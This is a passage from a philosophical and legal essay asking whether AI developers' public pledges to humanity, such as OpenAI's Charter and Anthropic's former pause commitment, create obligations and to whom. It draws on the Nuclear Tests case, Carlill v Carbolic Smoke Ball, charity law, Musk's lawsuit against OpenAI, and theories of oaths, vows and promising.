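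An electorate can do these things because it has a list of members, a day for voting and a rule for counting the votes, and humanity has none of these. Nobody voted on OpenAI's Charter, so there was no day on which humanity accepted it, and humanity will have no election in which to release the company or vote it out. A developer therefore can't use Norris's argument to excuse itself from a pledge that it believes the public no longer supports.

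### People who do not exist yet

A promise to whoever fits a description could include people born decades from now. Jonker defends such claims with the case of a man who sets a trap just inside his country's border. The law there gives no rights to people outside the country. Before anyone crosses, no particular traveller has a legal right against the man, but he already has a duty not to injure whoever does. Jonker thinks the man owes this duty to "whoever crosses the border", and that this unnamed person holds the matching right. Someone could reply that the right begins only when a traveller crosses. Jonker allows that the two descriptions may be equivalent, and in either case the injured traveller can complain.

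Future people raise a further difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Suppose a developer promises whoever is alive in 2100 that it will develop AI slowly from now on. Slower development would affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations different people would be born. If the developer breaks its promise, the people alive in 2100 may exist only because of the breach. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that it made them worse off.

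Jonker thinks that rights can survive this, because they limit what people may do and don't depend on comparing outcomes. Owens's view that breaking a promise can wrong someone without harming her supports this. Even so, a woman born in 2099 would have an odd complaint. Keeping the promise could never have done her any good, because she would not have existed if it had been kept, and on Riedener and Schwind's view a promise needs a point for the promisee's sake.

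Her complaint would be much stronger if the developer had promised a share of its profits to everyone alive in 2100. She would exist by then, and the developer could still pay her, no matter how its earlier choices had affected who was born.

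## How the law treats undertakings addressed to everyone

Courts have had to decide who may complain when someone breaks an undertaking to a very large audience. They reached a different answer for each of three kinds of undertaking: governments' announcements to the world, companies' public offers and charities' stated purposes. These answers can't settle what a developer morally owes the schoolteacher in Nairobi, because legal rules also serve other aims, such as keeping trivial lawsuits out of court. They are still useful, because judges had to name the people who could demand performance and explain why.

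### France's announcement that it would stop testing

Between 1966 and 1972 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Ramsden recounts what followed in *Not a Moot Point*, a 2026 review of such disputes. Australia and New Zealand sued in the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. France took no part in the case, but in 1974 its president and ministers announced that it would finish its atmospheric tests and then test only underground. Their statements included a diplomatic note, a press conference and a speech to the UN General Assembly.

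In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the Court held that these statements legally bound France because France had made them publicly and had intended to be bound, which the Court inferred from the statements and their circumstances. The Court also reasoned that international cooperation depends on good faith, so other states may trust such a declaration and "are entitled to require that the obligation thus created be respected." No state had accepted France's undertaking or given anything in return, but the Court held that neither acceptance nor exchange was necessary because the act was "strictly unilateral".

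The Court then closed the case without deciding whether the tests had been lawful, reasoning that Australia and New Zealand now had what they had asked for. Both countries disagreed, having argued that the French statements were ambiguous and conditional, and did not rule out underground tests. The Court answered that they could return to the Court if France broke its word.

This is the legal model that looks most like a pledge to humanity. It shows that lawyers can make sense of someone having a claim to the performance of an undertaking they never accepted. But it does not extend that claim to someone who refuses the undertaking. Australia and New Zealand objected to having French statements in place of a judgment, not to France stopping the tests. They were like the bus driver who opposes a developer's whole project but would still welcome its safety tests.

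The Court's wording also makes the obligation directed, because it gives other states standing to insist on performance. But it gives this standing only to "interested States", such as France's neighbours in the Pacific. A fisherman on an atoll downwind of the tests had more to fear from the fallout than the officials who represented those states, but at most his government could complain for him.

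States are also unusually likely to hear a promise addressed to everyone. The United Nations had 138 members in 1974, each with a foreign ministry whose staff monitored other governments' announcements, so a state that stayed silent had probably chosen to. The Court therefore never had to decide whether France owed anything to someone who had not heard its announcement, which is the hard question in the farmer's case.

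### The International Law Commission's principles

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, turned the judgment into ten general principles, the *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States*. Four of them bear on pledges to humanity.

- **Addressees.** A state may address a declaration to one state, to several, to other bodies or to "the international community as a whole". The Commission put the French statements in the last group, though they concerned Australia, New Zealand and some of their neighbours more directly.
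- **Clarity.** A declaration binds only if its terms are clear and specific, and in case of doubt one should read it narrowly.
- **Reactions.** To work out what a declaration does, one must consider how others responded to it as well as its content and circumstances.
- **Revocation.** A state can't revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. What matters is whether the declaration had terms about revocation, how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

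The principle on clarity supports the earlier reading of OpenAI's Charter, that the clause about ceasing to compete with a safer rival and helping it instead is a better candidate for a promise than the mission to benefit everyone. Reading doubtful terms narrowly makes sense between governments, which guard their freedom and can negotiate a treaty if they want a firmer commitment. It is less fair to the public, which can't negotiate with a developer and didn't choose the words. In ordinary contracts, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it.

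As an example of reactions, the Commission cites how states without nuclear weapons responded to statements that the five main nuclear powers made to them in 1995. They doubted that the statements were binding, and the Commission judged from the wording that they were right. This is a sensible way to use public scepticism. If most readers took a company's "commitment" for advertising, that is some evidence about what the company communicated. The case of the unreliable friend is different, because everybody understands that he has promised even though nobody believes him.

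The principle on revocation falls between Hobbes's view, that anyone who can release himself is not bound, and the view that only the promisee can end a promise. It gives a mixed result when applied to Anthropic's old commitment to pause. Anthropic had always kept a power to revise its policy, which counts in its favour, but people who took jobs there because of the commitment had relied on it, which counts against Anthropic. Under the law of treaties, a change of circumstances normally counts only if the parties did not foresee it, and in 2023 anyone could have foreseen that Anthropic would have careless competitors. Anthropic's discovery that its tests gave ambiguous results is a better candidate for such a change.

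OpenAI left itself little room to plead changed circumstances. When it created a company for investors in 2019, it wrote that it was committed to its mission "regardless of how the world evolves", according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit leaders and former OpenAI staff.

None of the ten principles gives the addressees the power to release a state from its declaration. A state that has declared something to the whole world can withdraw if it has good enough grounds, without collecting waivers from everyone. This prevents a single holdout from keeping a useful model from eight billion people. But the power of release is one of the usual features of a claim, so without it the obligation is less like an ordinary promise than it first appears.

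The Commission did not settle why declarations bind. It admitted that in practice it is often hard to tell whether the legal effects come from the intention a state has expressed or from the expectations it has raised. Owens and Scanlon disagree about much the same question. The Commission limited its principles to formal declarations that a state makes intending to create obligations.

### Rubin's objections

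The American legal scholar Alfred Rubin thought the Court had invented its rule. He pointed out in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations* (1977) that only six of the fifteen judges had agreed with the crucial paragraphs. Five disagreed, and four declined to take a position because nobody had argued the point before them. The count has mattered less since the Commission adopted the rule in 2006, but Rubin's doubts about the reasoning still matter.

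Rubin thought the older cases were weak support because none was much like an announcement to the world. In the best known, Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat in 1919 that Norway would make no difficulties over Danish claims to Greenland. Rubin regarded this as part of a negotiation in which each side wanted something. In other cases, a government had given assurances to a court during a lawsuit.

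Rubin also questioned the appeal to good faith. He suggested that if good faith has any direct force in international law, it forbids a state to take two inconsistent positions at the same time. A state that changes its announced policy from one year to the next does not break that rule. Some writers who accept that declarations have legal effects therefore think a later declaration can replace an earlier one. France had taken this view itself when Egypt declared in 1957 how it would run the Suez Canal. The French delegate told the Security Council that Egypt could amend or annul its declaration as unilaterally as it had made it.

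This is a good objection to using good faith as the whole explanation. Good faith requires people to keep their obligations, but we first have to know that they have one. The Court could answer that the obligation comes from the intention to be bound, and that good faith only explains why others may count on it. This answer is close to Owens's view of promising as a power. But it gives someone who doubts that such a power exists no reason to accept it, so the case isn't independent proof of the power.

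The Court also had a practical motive for treating France's statements as binding. As Ramsden points out, doing so let it avoid ruling on the interests of the nuclear powers. This convenience makes the judgment weaker evidence of what people generally think a public declaration does.

### When a binding assurance is not enough

Ramsden reviews five later human rights cases in which one state asked the Court for an urgent order against another. The requesting state had to show a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. The other state replied, more or less explicitly, that its own assurances or safeguards had removed that risk.

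| Case | What the state told the Court | What the Court did |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium v. Senegal, 2009 | Chad's former president, Hissène Habré, would not leave Senegal during the case | Made no order |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar, 2020 | It was helping displaced Rohingya to return and punishing past violence | Made an order, noting the lack of concrete measures and reports of continuing abuse |
| Armenia v. Azerbaijan, 2023 | It would protect the people of Nagorno-Karabakh and let them leave or return | Held that the undertakings were binding, but made an order anyway |
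| South Africa v. Israel, 2024 | It was easing conditions in Gaza, and incitement to harm civilians could be a crime | Made an order |
| Nicaragua v. Germany, 2024 | Its law strictly controlled arms exports to Israel | Made no order |

Ramsden finds a gradual but incomplete change. In 1974 the Court asked only whether France meant to be bound, and presumed that it would comply. In the newer cases it seems also to have considered the state's record and how much was at stake. Some of the results may have a simpler explanation, since Senegal's assurance was precise and Myanmar's was vague. Azerbaijan's case is harder to explain that way. The Court objected that the undertakings did not protect people who felt forced to flee, but its order also covered matters that Azerbaijan had already promised to address. One judge, Abdul Koroma, protested that this was not the Court's business once a state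 had bound itself.

The majority's approach seems right, and it applies to developers too. Whether a pledge binds its maker is a separate question from whether other people should give up their own protection because of it. The official who shelved her draft rule after a lobbyist showed her a pledge might have had a good claim to the promised tests. She would still have been unwise to rely on that claim alone if the company had a poor record, or if a breach could kill people before she could complain.

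The European Court of Human Rights has stricter rules. A government can ask it to close a case over the applicant's objection, but the government must admit the violation and undertake to put it right. In 2024 the court closed 397 cases after such declarations. It examines them carefully because the applicant loses a hearing. Silence might be enough to treat a promise as accepted if it only adds to a person's protection, but the public's silence is a much weaker ground when a developer offers a pledge as a substitute for regulation, because the public then loses something too.

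### An offer to all the world

Contract law covers individuals, whom the Nuclear Tests judgment left out. During an influenza epidemic in 1891, the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company ran advertisements in London newspapers for a rubber ball that puffed carbolic acid into the user's nose. It offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought a ball, used it as directed for about two months and caught influenza, but the company refused to pay her.

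In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the English Court of Appeal held that the company owed Mrs Carlill the £100 it had advertised to anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed. The company argued that the advertisement was mere puffery, that nobody can make a contract with the whole world, and that she had never told it she accepted. The judges thought the company's advertised bank deposit of £1,000 showed that it was serious. Lord Justice Bowen answered the second argument by explaining that the company had made an offer to everyone, but had contracts only with the people who came forward and did what it asked. Mrs Carlill did not have to tell the company she accepted, just as a person can accept the offer of a reward for a lost dog by finding it, without first writing to the owner.

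Individuals can hold claims under a promise made to a large audience, even if the promisor does not know their names. The company owed the money to Carlill herself, and no other customer could have waived her claim. This supports the view that the island ferry company owes a place on the boat to the visitor who read its notice.

The legal model helps the donor and the employee more than the schoolteacher. Carlill had to do something, but AI developers mostly don't ask readers of their pledges to do anything. A developer that offers $10,000 to anyone who finds a dangerous flaw in its model is in the smoke ball company's position. A pledge to delay a dangerous model is different, because nobody can earn the delay by completing a task.

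English courts enforce a promise only if the promisee gives or does something in exchange, or if the promisor makes it in a formal deed. Carlill met the exchange requirement by taking the trouble to use the ball at the company's request. This requirement should not carry over to morality, because it helps judges decide which promises courts should spend time on and is little guide to which promises are morally binding. An aunt who promises her nephew a bicycle owes it to him even if he does nothing in return.

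Whether a promisee must know of the promise is a harder question. In 1927 the High Court of Australia refused a reward to a man named Clarke, whose information had helped to convict the murderers of two policemen, because he had given it to clear his own name and not in response to the offer. Under Germany's Civil Code, anyone who publicly promises a reward for an act owes it even to a person who acted without the reward in mind. German lawyers treat the public promise as binding by itself, while common lawyers look for an agreement. Both rules work well enough in practice, so neither shows that a promisee must know of the promise. The German rule does show that it is not absurd for people who have never heard of an undertaking to have a claim under it.

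The two approaches also differ over withdrawal. Under the common law, a person can usually withdraw an offer until someone accepts it, though Rubin notes that this sometimes changes once the other party has begun to perform or has foreseeably relied on the offer to her detriment. American courts sometimes enforce a promise because of such reliance even without a contract. In Rubin's survey, apart from some cases about business bids, they seemed to do this only when the stronger party had led the weaker one to act to its detriment and then backed out, and either bargaining power was very unequal or a franchise was at stake. An engineer who moved across the world to work for a developer because of its safety pledge has roughly this kind of complaint, but people who did not act on the pledge do not.

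### A purpose that nobody can claim for herself

If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her grandson, he can sue a trustee who misspends it, but if she leaves it to relieve poverty in her town, no poor resident can demand a share. English judges long ago held that a private trust needs somebody who can ask a court to enforce it. They made an exception for charitable purposes, such as education, because a public official could act instead. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, traces this to an old rule that the Crown looks after the public interest. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, does most of this enforcement.

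Courts therefore hold a charity's trustees to a real obligation, but no individual beneficiary can sue to enforce it. In 1964 the California Supreme Court gave a practical reason for this limit, which was to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. If any of the town's poor could sue over any grant, the trustees might spend the whole fund on legal fees.

The schoolteacher lacks standing to sue a charity for a practical reason, so her lack of standing is poor evidence that it owes her nothing morally. The remedy is better evidence. When the attorney general wins, the trustees have to put the money back into the fund, and no poor resident receives damages. If the purpose becomes impossible, a court can direct the money to a similar purpose without asking the beneficiaries to release anyone from an obligation. The obligation therefore looks undirected, or at least owed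 to the public as a body.

On one of those descriptions, the attorney general is like the prosecutor in Darwall's comparison, who acts for the moral community against a wrongdoer. On the other, she is like a parent who presses a child's claim. The law doesn't clearly settle which view is right. She is harder to see as humanity's parent, though, because her authority comes from the voters of one state. The people of Delaware and California elect the officials who supervise OpenAI, and the schoolteacher can't vote them out if they neglect her.

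### A fiduciary duty to humanity

Business partners, like trustees, are fiduciaries. Latsonas takes his title from *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case of 1928. Meinhard and Salmon had leased a building together, and when the lease was about to end, the landlord offered Salmon a larger deal. Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that partners owe each other "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", so Salmon had to share the opportunity. Salmon owed this loyalty to Meinhard, and it was Meinhard who sued.

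OpenAI's phrase about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity uses the language of this relationship, but the second party is missing. *Not for Private Gain* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2017 that humanity as a whole was the only group OpenAI wanted to be "accountable to", and telling Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors." A company can benefit people without being accountable to them, just as someone who promises a friend to pay the friend's parents a surprise visit benefits the parents without being accountable to them.

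Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty this broad could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all." Its breadth is a problem mainly if the duty is meant to determine what OpenAI should build or how to share it. People's interests conflict, and no company can put everyone's first. But a trustee with several beneficiaries has the same difficulty, and the law deals with it by requiring her to treat them even-handedly and not to profit at their expense. A duty to humanity could similarly leave OpenAI wide discretion over how to benefit people while clearly forbidding its managers to keep for themselves what they held for everyone.

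Whether OpenAI had a legal duty of this kind depends on its 2015 certificate of incorporation as well as the Charter. The certificate dedicated OpenAI's property to a charitable purpose and barred private gain. On that basis, the letter *Not for Private Gain* argued that the nonprofit's directors owed a special fiduciary duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. The letter opposed a plan to move control to a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public good. It warned that under the plan only shareholders could sue over that balance, and they would have strong reason to favour profit.

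OpenAI completed a revised version of the plan in October 2025. According to Latsonas, the nonprofit can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and the mission takes priority in safety and security decisions. In other decisions, the directors weigh the mission against shareholders' interests. Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if they neglected the public benefit, but Delaware's courts have not yet decided what that weighing requires of directors.

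### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued it in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning itself into a business. He sued as a donor, not as one of the eight billion people OpenAI had said it would benefit, and much of the case concerned whether a donor may sue over such a breach.

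In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She called the existence of a trust "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and noted evidence that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit company. Fortune (2025) quotes Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor who compared donors to parents, who can't decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Without a binding contract, she said, a donor can't stop a nonprofit from converting. But parents usually give without conditions, and Musk said he had attached one to his gift.

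OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to dismiss the claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. She refused in January 2026. In the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, she listed those who may enforce a charitable trust as the attorney general or a similar official, the trustees, the settlor (the person who gave the property) and anyone else with a special interest in the trust. Musk qualified as a settlor. Latsonas writes that donors can't sue over how a charity uses their money, which was once the usual rule, but the judge followed a more recent trend toward allowing such suits.

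One reason she gave for letting donors sue was society's interest in honouring their reasonable expectations, a reason Scanlon would recognise. Musk was also like the son who has been promised that someone will visit his parents. Musk could demand that OpenAI serve its purpose, though he was not its intended beneficiary, and he asked that the $150 billion he sought go to a charitable trust rather than to him.

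The order also quotes private notes from 2017 by Greg Brockman, another founder. He and Altman had told Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that he didn't want to say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp" (a for-profit company with a social purpose) "then it was a lie." He added that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him." These are one man's notes to himself, but they suggest that an insider took the word "committed" seriously and thought of Musk, the donor, as the person who would be wronged. A Microsoft executive who heard of OpenAI's commercial plans in 2018 similarly wondered whether its big donors knew. Neither man mentioned wronging the public in these remarks.

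The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the verdict was only advisory, but that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026).

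Deadlines for lawsuits exist because memories fade and people need to know when a dispute is over. They don't cancel what someone morally owes. A man who borrowed $500 from his sister still ought to repay her after the deadline for suing has passed. So the verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept its word to its donors.

### The agreement with California's attorney general

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) records that Musk and his fellow plaintiffs named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a defendant because he had not responded to their efforts to add him as a plaintiff. Bonta was free to stay out, since an official who enforces a duty for the public can decide not to, just as a promisee can let a matter drop. But the public has to live with the official's decision.

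Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, dealt with OpenAI directly. Latsonas recounts that they raised the possibility of blocking the restructuring out of concern for the charitable mission, and that long negotiations led to an agreement. In California, the agreement was an October 2025 memorandum of understanding between Bonta's office and OpenAI.

If OpenAI departs from the memorandum, Bonta's office can complain both because OpenAI gave its word to that office and because the office is responsible for protecting charitable assets in California. A resident of the state can't complain on either ground. American courts usually treat members of the public as people who merely stand to gain from a company's agreement with the government, which is Talya's position when Jonker promises to help Stephanie move. A Californian who thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement can write to the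 attorney general and vote against him if he ignores the letter, while the schoolteacher in Nairobi can write to him but can't vote in California.

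## Obligations without a promisee in vows, oaths and shared practices

A pledge to humanity might morally bind a developer much as charity law binds trustees, without giving the schoolteacher in Nairobi or anyone else a claim. On this view, it doesn't matter that she has never heard of the pledge, because the obligation isn't owed to her and so doesn't depend on her acceptance. It is harder to explain why the developer would be bound at all.

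### Oaths and the missing promisee

Oaths are the best evidence that such obligations exist. Fruh (2019), in *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, argues that oaths create moral obligations as promises do, although an oath has no promisee. A new doctor who recites the Hippocratic Oath seems to take on an obligation, but it is hard to say to whom. Liberman, in *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*, rejects three candidates and refers readers to Fruh for the detailed defence. The first is the doctor's current patients, but she doesn't have any yet. The second is her future patients, but they are in no position to accept the oath, and it binds her whether or not they agree with it. The third is the medical profession, but saying that a profession can accept a promise would stretch the idea of a promise.

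A pledge to humanity might be owed to similar parties: the people the developer already deals with; the billions of others its models may affect, who have accepted nothing; and humanity as a body, which has no means of accepting.

The argument about future patients is the weakest, because it assumes that a promisee must be able to accept a promise when it is made. If Liberto is right that acceptance can come later, the doctor could be making a promise to whoever becomes her patient. But the ancient version of the oath supports Fruh. It forbids doctors to give anyone a lethal drug, even on request. A dying patient who asks for one is the person this clause most concerns, yet he can't release his doctor from her oath.

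The legal scholar Ethan Leib thinks theorists of promising have been too quick to assume that nobody has a claim under an oath. Leib (2024), in *Contract as Vow or Oath*, points out that rulers in ancient China swore oaths to conclude peace treaties, that "blood brothers" under the Song dynasty vowed to share their wealth, and that couples still make marriage vows. In these cases each side swears to the other, so the promisee is easy to identify. Calling something an oath therefore doesn't settle whether anyone has a claim under it. A developer's pledge is more like the doctor's oath, since nobody swears anything to the developer in return.

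Fruh also concludes, more generally, that a theory of promising should explain oaths and vows as well as ordinary promises. This is a problem for Scanlon, whose Principle F requires someone who wants assurance about what the promisor will do, because an oath seems to bind the doctor even if nobody wanted assurance from her. Fruh suggests that theories of promising as a normative power will do better. That is plausible for the basic idea that people can bind themselves by saying so, but less plausible for Owens's and Shiffrin's versions, because Owens explains the power by the authority a promisee gains, and Shiffrin by the right a promisor transfers. Leib notes that Owens provisionally treats vows as something different, which people take only upon themselves and which have no provision for release.

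Scanlon's defenders could likewise say that oaths need a separate explanation. That seems fair, since a good account of why a man must repay his sister does not have to cover the Hippocratic Oath too. But they would then need something other than Principle F to explain why a pledge without a promisee is binding.

### Vows to oneself and vows to God

Fruh uses "vow" for a commitment about an especially important matter. Liberman uses it for a private commitment that allows no excuses except impossibility or an honest accident. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month may reasonably accept a glass of champagne from a friend's mother who would be deeply offended by a refusal, but if he has vowed not to drink, he has to refuse it.

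Breaking such a vow is not morally wrong in itself. In Liberman's example, Alma is a graduate student thinking of quitting. If she and her friend Bart have promised each other to stay until they finish their qualifying exams, she wrongs him by leaving. If she leaves after making only a solemn private vow to finish, people may think her foolish or weak-willed, but she has done nothing immoral. A pledge to humanity of this kind would create no moral obligation, directed or undirected. However, Liberman distinguishes the private commitment from the public statement, which can bind people whatever they are thinking, as an oath binds a witness to tell the truth. Developers make their pledges in public, so the question is what a public statement adds.

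Liberman thinks it is rational to make a vow without exceptions only if the vow depends on a role that one can leave. A county clerk named Kim vows to uphold the law. Years later the law requires her to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, which is against her religion. She can issue the licences, break her vow or resign, and resigning is the only way to escape the vow without breaking it. People can't redefine a role to suit themselves. A man who has vowed always to support his wife and then fails to defend her cooking against his parents can't claim to have taken on the new role of a husband who supports her in everything except cooking.

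By the same reasoning, a developer that had vowed never to train powerful models without adequate safeguards could not keep training them and escape the vow by saying it had become a developer that insists on safeguards only when its competitors do. It could escape the vow by leaving the business, but then it would not be training such models.

In New Advent's translation of *Question 88. Vows*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas defines a vow as a promise made to God, so he thinks every vow has a promisee. People can make a vow silently because God sees their thoughts, though they sometimes speak it aloud so that others can witness it. Aquinas thinks that someone who breaks a vow is unfaithful to God, but that God doesn't need what people promise or any assurance that they will deliver it. In his view, people make vows for their own benefit, to fix their wills on something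 good.

A merchant who vows to feed the poor owes it to God to feed them. The poor would benefit but, like the parents in Roth's example, have no claim. Adding a promisee to a vow does not by itself give the beneficiaries a claim.

Whether a vow has a promisee affects how the person who made it can be released. Aquinas recognises that keeping a vow may turn out to be evil, useless or an obstacle to a greater good. The person who made it should not normally decide this for himself, because he does not stand in God's place. He has to ask a prelate, a senior churchman, who can cancel the vow or replace it with another obligation. If the prelate cancels it without any apparent cause, the person who breaks it still sins. A secular company that makes a vow to nobody has no promisee to wrong, but it also has no one who can release it on a promisee's behalf when circumstances change.

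### Taking advantage of a shared practice

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, explains the duty to keep promises without appealing to God or to a special power. Promising is a social institution whose central rule is that anyone who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless some excuse applies. People have a moral duty to follow this rule because of a general principle of fairness, which requires them to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Someone who gains trust by making a promise and then breaks it takes unfair advantage of people who keep their word, much like a passenger who rides the tram without paying.

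Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Promising*, note that Rawls changed his account of promising over the years but always based it on a practice. Ronquist, in *Conventionalism and the Wrong of Promise Breaking*, writes that part of the appeal of this approach is that it explains why people can create obligations at will by promising but not in other ways. A woman can bind herself by saying "I promise" but not by snapping her fingers, because only the first is a shared practice for taking on obligations.

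The theory also explains how a developer's pledge differs from Alma's private vow. Alma gained nothing from other people by making her vow, whereas a developer may gain donations, recruits and the patience of regulators. Its pledge can bring those benefits only because people generally keep their promises. Rawls's wording of the rule doesn't mention a listener, so the developer can have an obligation even if the farmer has never heard of it, unless "appropriate circumstances" include being heard. Rawls said little about what they include.

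A shared practice can make a pledge binding only to the extent that its participants treat such pledges as binding. Few people think a company needs permission to rewrite its mission statement, but many object when a company writes "we commit" and then changes course.

### Whether everyone can be the victim

Scanlon objects that theories like Rawls's misplace the harm of a broken promise. On Rawls's theory, a woman who breaks a promise to feed her neighbour's cat is as unfair to a man on another continent as she is to her neighbour.

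*Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) agrees that basing promises on fair play makes the obligation "too impersonal", and tries to repair the practice theory by returning to H. L. A. Hart's work, which Rawls had been developing. Kolodny and Wallace's hybrid theory instead adds Scanlon's principle about expectations.

If the promisee is everyone, Rawls's theory seems to pick out roughly the right victims. Breaking the pledge is unfair to everyone who takes part in promising, which is everyone except infants and a few others. But the theory gets their complaint wrong. If the developer breaks two promises in one week, one to pay its caterer and one to humanity to have its model tested, the schoolteacher has the same kind of complaint about both on Rawls's theory, because both times the company has taken advantage of a practice she helps to maintain. If she were a promisee, she would have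 a further complaint about the tests, just as the caterer would about the bill.

People who doubt that she is a promisee can accept this result. If the developer owes the tests to nobody, a theory that gives nobody a special complaint about them is correct about this case. Rawls's theory is impersonal, which is a serious defect in the case of the neighbour's cat, where everyone agrees who the victim is. But this counts against the theory's account of a pledge to humanity only if one already thinks that each person has a claim.

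### What the public would have and what it would lack

In *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, Liberman (2020) imagines a doctor on a plane who ignores the crew's call to help a sick passenger because she wants to keep watching her film. The other passengers can blame her, but only the sick man can resent or forgive her as the person she failed.

Applied to the small developer that promised humanity outside tests, the difference looks like this.

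| | If the developer owes the tests to the schoolteacher | If it owes them to nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism | She can blame the developer, and so can anyone else | She can blame the developer, and so can anyone else |
| Demands | She can insist on the tests in her own name, or let the matter drop | She can call for the tests, as anyone can |
| Release | She can waive her own claim | Nobody can release the developer |
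| Apology and redress | The developer owes them to her | The developer should admit its fault and do what it can to put things right, but has some choice about how |
| Revision | The developer needs her release, or a reason strong enough to outweigh her claim | The developer needs a good enough reason, but nobody's agreement |

If the obligation is undirected, the public loses most over redress. The developer might make up for skipping the tests by later giving a large sum to a safety institute in Geneva. The schoolteacher could argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, but not that the developer should have offered her something. She would still have a separate claim if the untested model injured her.

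On the undirected view, the developer has more freedom to revise its pledge than an ordinary promisor has, but less than someone who has merely announced a plan. It can't drop the pledge at will because, as Hobbes argued, an obligation that a person can cancel whenever she likes is not an obligation. But it has no promisee whose decision it would be overriding, so it can act on its own assessment of the reasons. If that assessment is wrong, it has failed in its obligation, and anyone can say so.

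### Withdrawing a pledge before anyone relies on it

Suppose the small developer withdraws its pledge after a week, on the page where the pledge appeared, and explains why. Nobody has yet given the developer money, taken a job there or shelved a draft rule because of the pledge.

In Liberman's example, a man announces to his elderly neighbour and the neighbour's landscaper that he has resolved to mow the neighbour's lawn. If he changes his mind and warns them both in time, the landscaper has nothing to resent. The neighbour may not either, unless the man had said he would mow the lawn "so long as you want me to". That condition leaves the decision to the neighbour, so a warning no longer seems enough.

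If the developer's pledge only raised expectations, the public is in the landscaper's position, and the developer has done all it had to by giving notice. If members of the public are promisees, they are more like the neighbour who was told that the plan depended on him.

A third answer, based on the undirected view, is that a developer that openly withdraws its pledge may still do wrong, depending on its reasons. Similarly, a doctor who renounces her oath a week after graduating but goes on practising seems to do wrong, even if she announces it in the newspaper and has not yet seen a patient.

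The developer might withdraw from its pledge because it discovered that the tests would teach dozens of contractors how to make a dangerous virus. That is a good reason, and few people would criticise it. If it withdrew because the tests would delay its sales by two months, it would be acting wrongly, though it would not wrong anyone in particular. Delay is an obvious consequence of testing, and the developer accepted it by making the pledge.

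The hardest case arises when the developer comes to believe, on reasonable but disputed grounds, that its own staff would do the tests better. If the obligation is undirected, the developer may switch as long as it is right about this. If it owes outside tests to people who have accepted its promise, it may not make that decision alone. Switching could wrong them even if its staff were excellent, just as Ann wrongs Ben if she makes him walk home for the sake of his health.

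Under Rawls's theory, the developer can be bound even if it withdraws this early, when it has hardly had time to gain anything from its pledge. Rawls holds that using the opportunities an institution offers can create obligations, as accepting its benefits can, and the developer used such an opportunity when it made the pledge.

### Too weak to matter, or too hard to escape

An obligation that nobody can claim can still be weighty, because how much an obligation weighs does not depend on whether it is directed. Liberman imagines two strangers on a delayed plane, one of whom promises the other that she will write a bad review of the airline. The other will never know whether she did, and the review will make no difference to the airline. This obligation is directed, but breaking it would be a minor failing. A librarian who burns the only copy of an ancient play to free shelf space may wrong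 no one in particular, but he does something much worse. An undirected obligation to test a dangerous model could also be very weighty, because so much depends on the tests.

The objection is more convincing about enforcement. If Ann drives off without Ben, he will notice and complain. If eight billion people have the same standing to complain about a developer, each can leave it to somebody else, and the company can wait for the bad publicity to pass. This is a good reason to give someone the job of complaining, as charity law does with the attorney general, but not to think that the developer has no obligation.

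The opposite objection is that an undirected obligation is too strong, because nobody can release the developer from it. Suppose a developer pledges to hold back a model for six months, and everyone in the world comes to want it sooner. They could all waive their claims if they had separate ones, but an undirected obligation leaves them nothing to waive. Even so, it would be absurd to conclude that the developer must keep the model from them. Their agreement matters as a reason rather than as a waiver, because the developer made the pledge for their sake and the delay has no point if none of them wants it.

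When people disagree, an undirected obligation is easier to escape than a directed one, because a lone objector has no claim to insist on. Her objection is one consideration among many, and the developer may go ahead if it has strong enough reasons.

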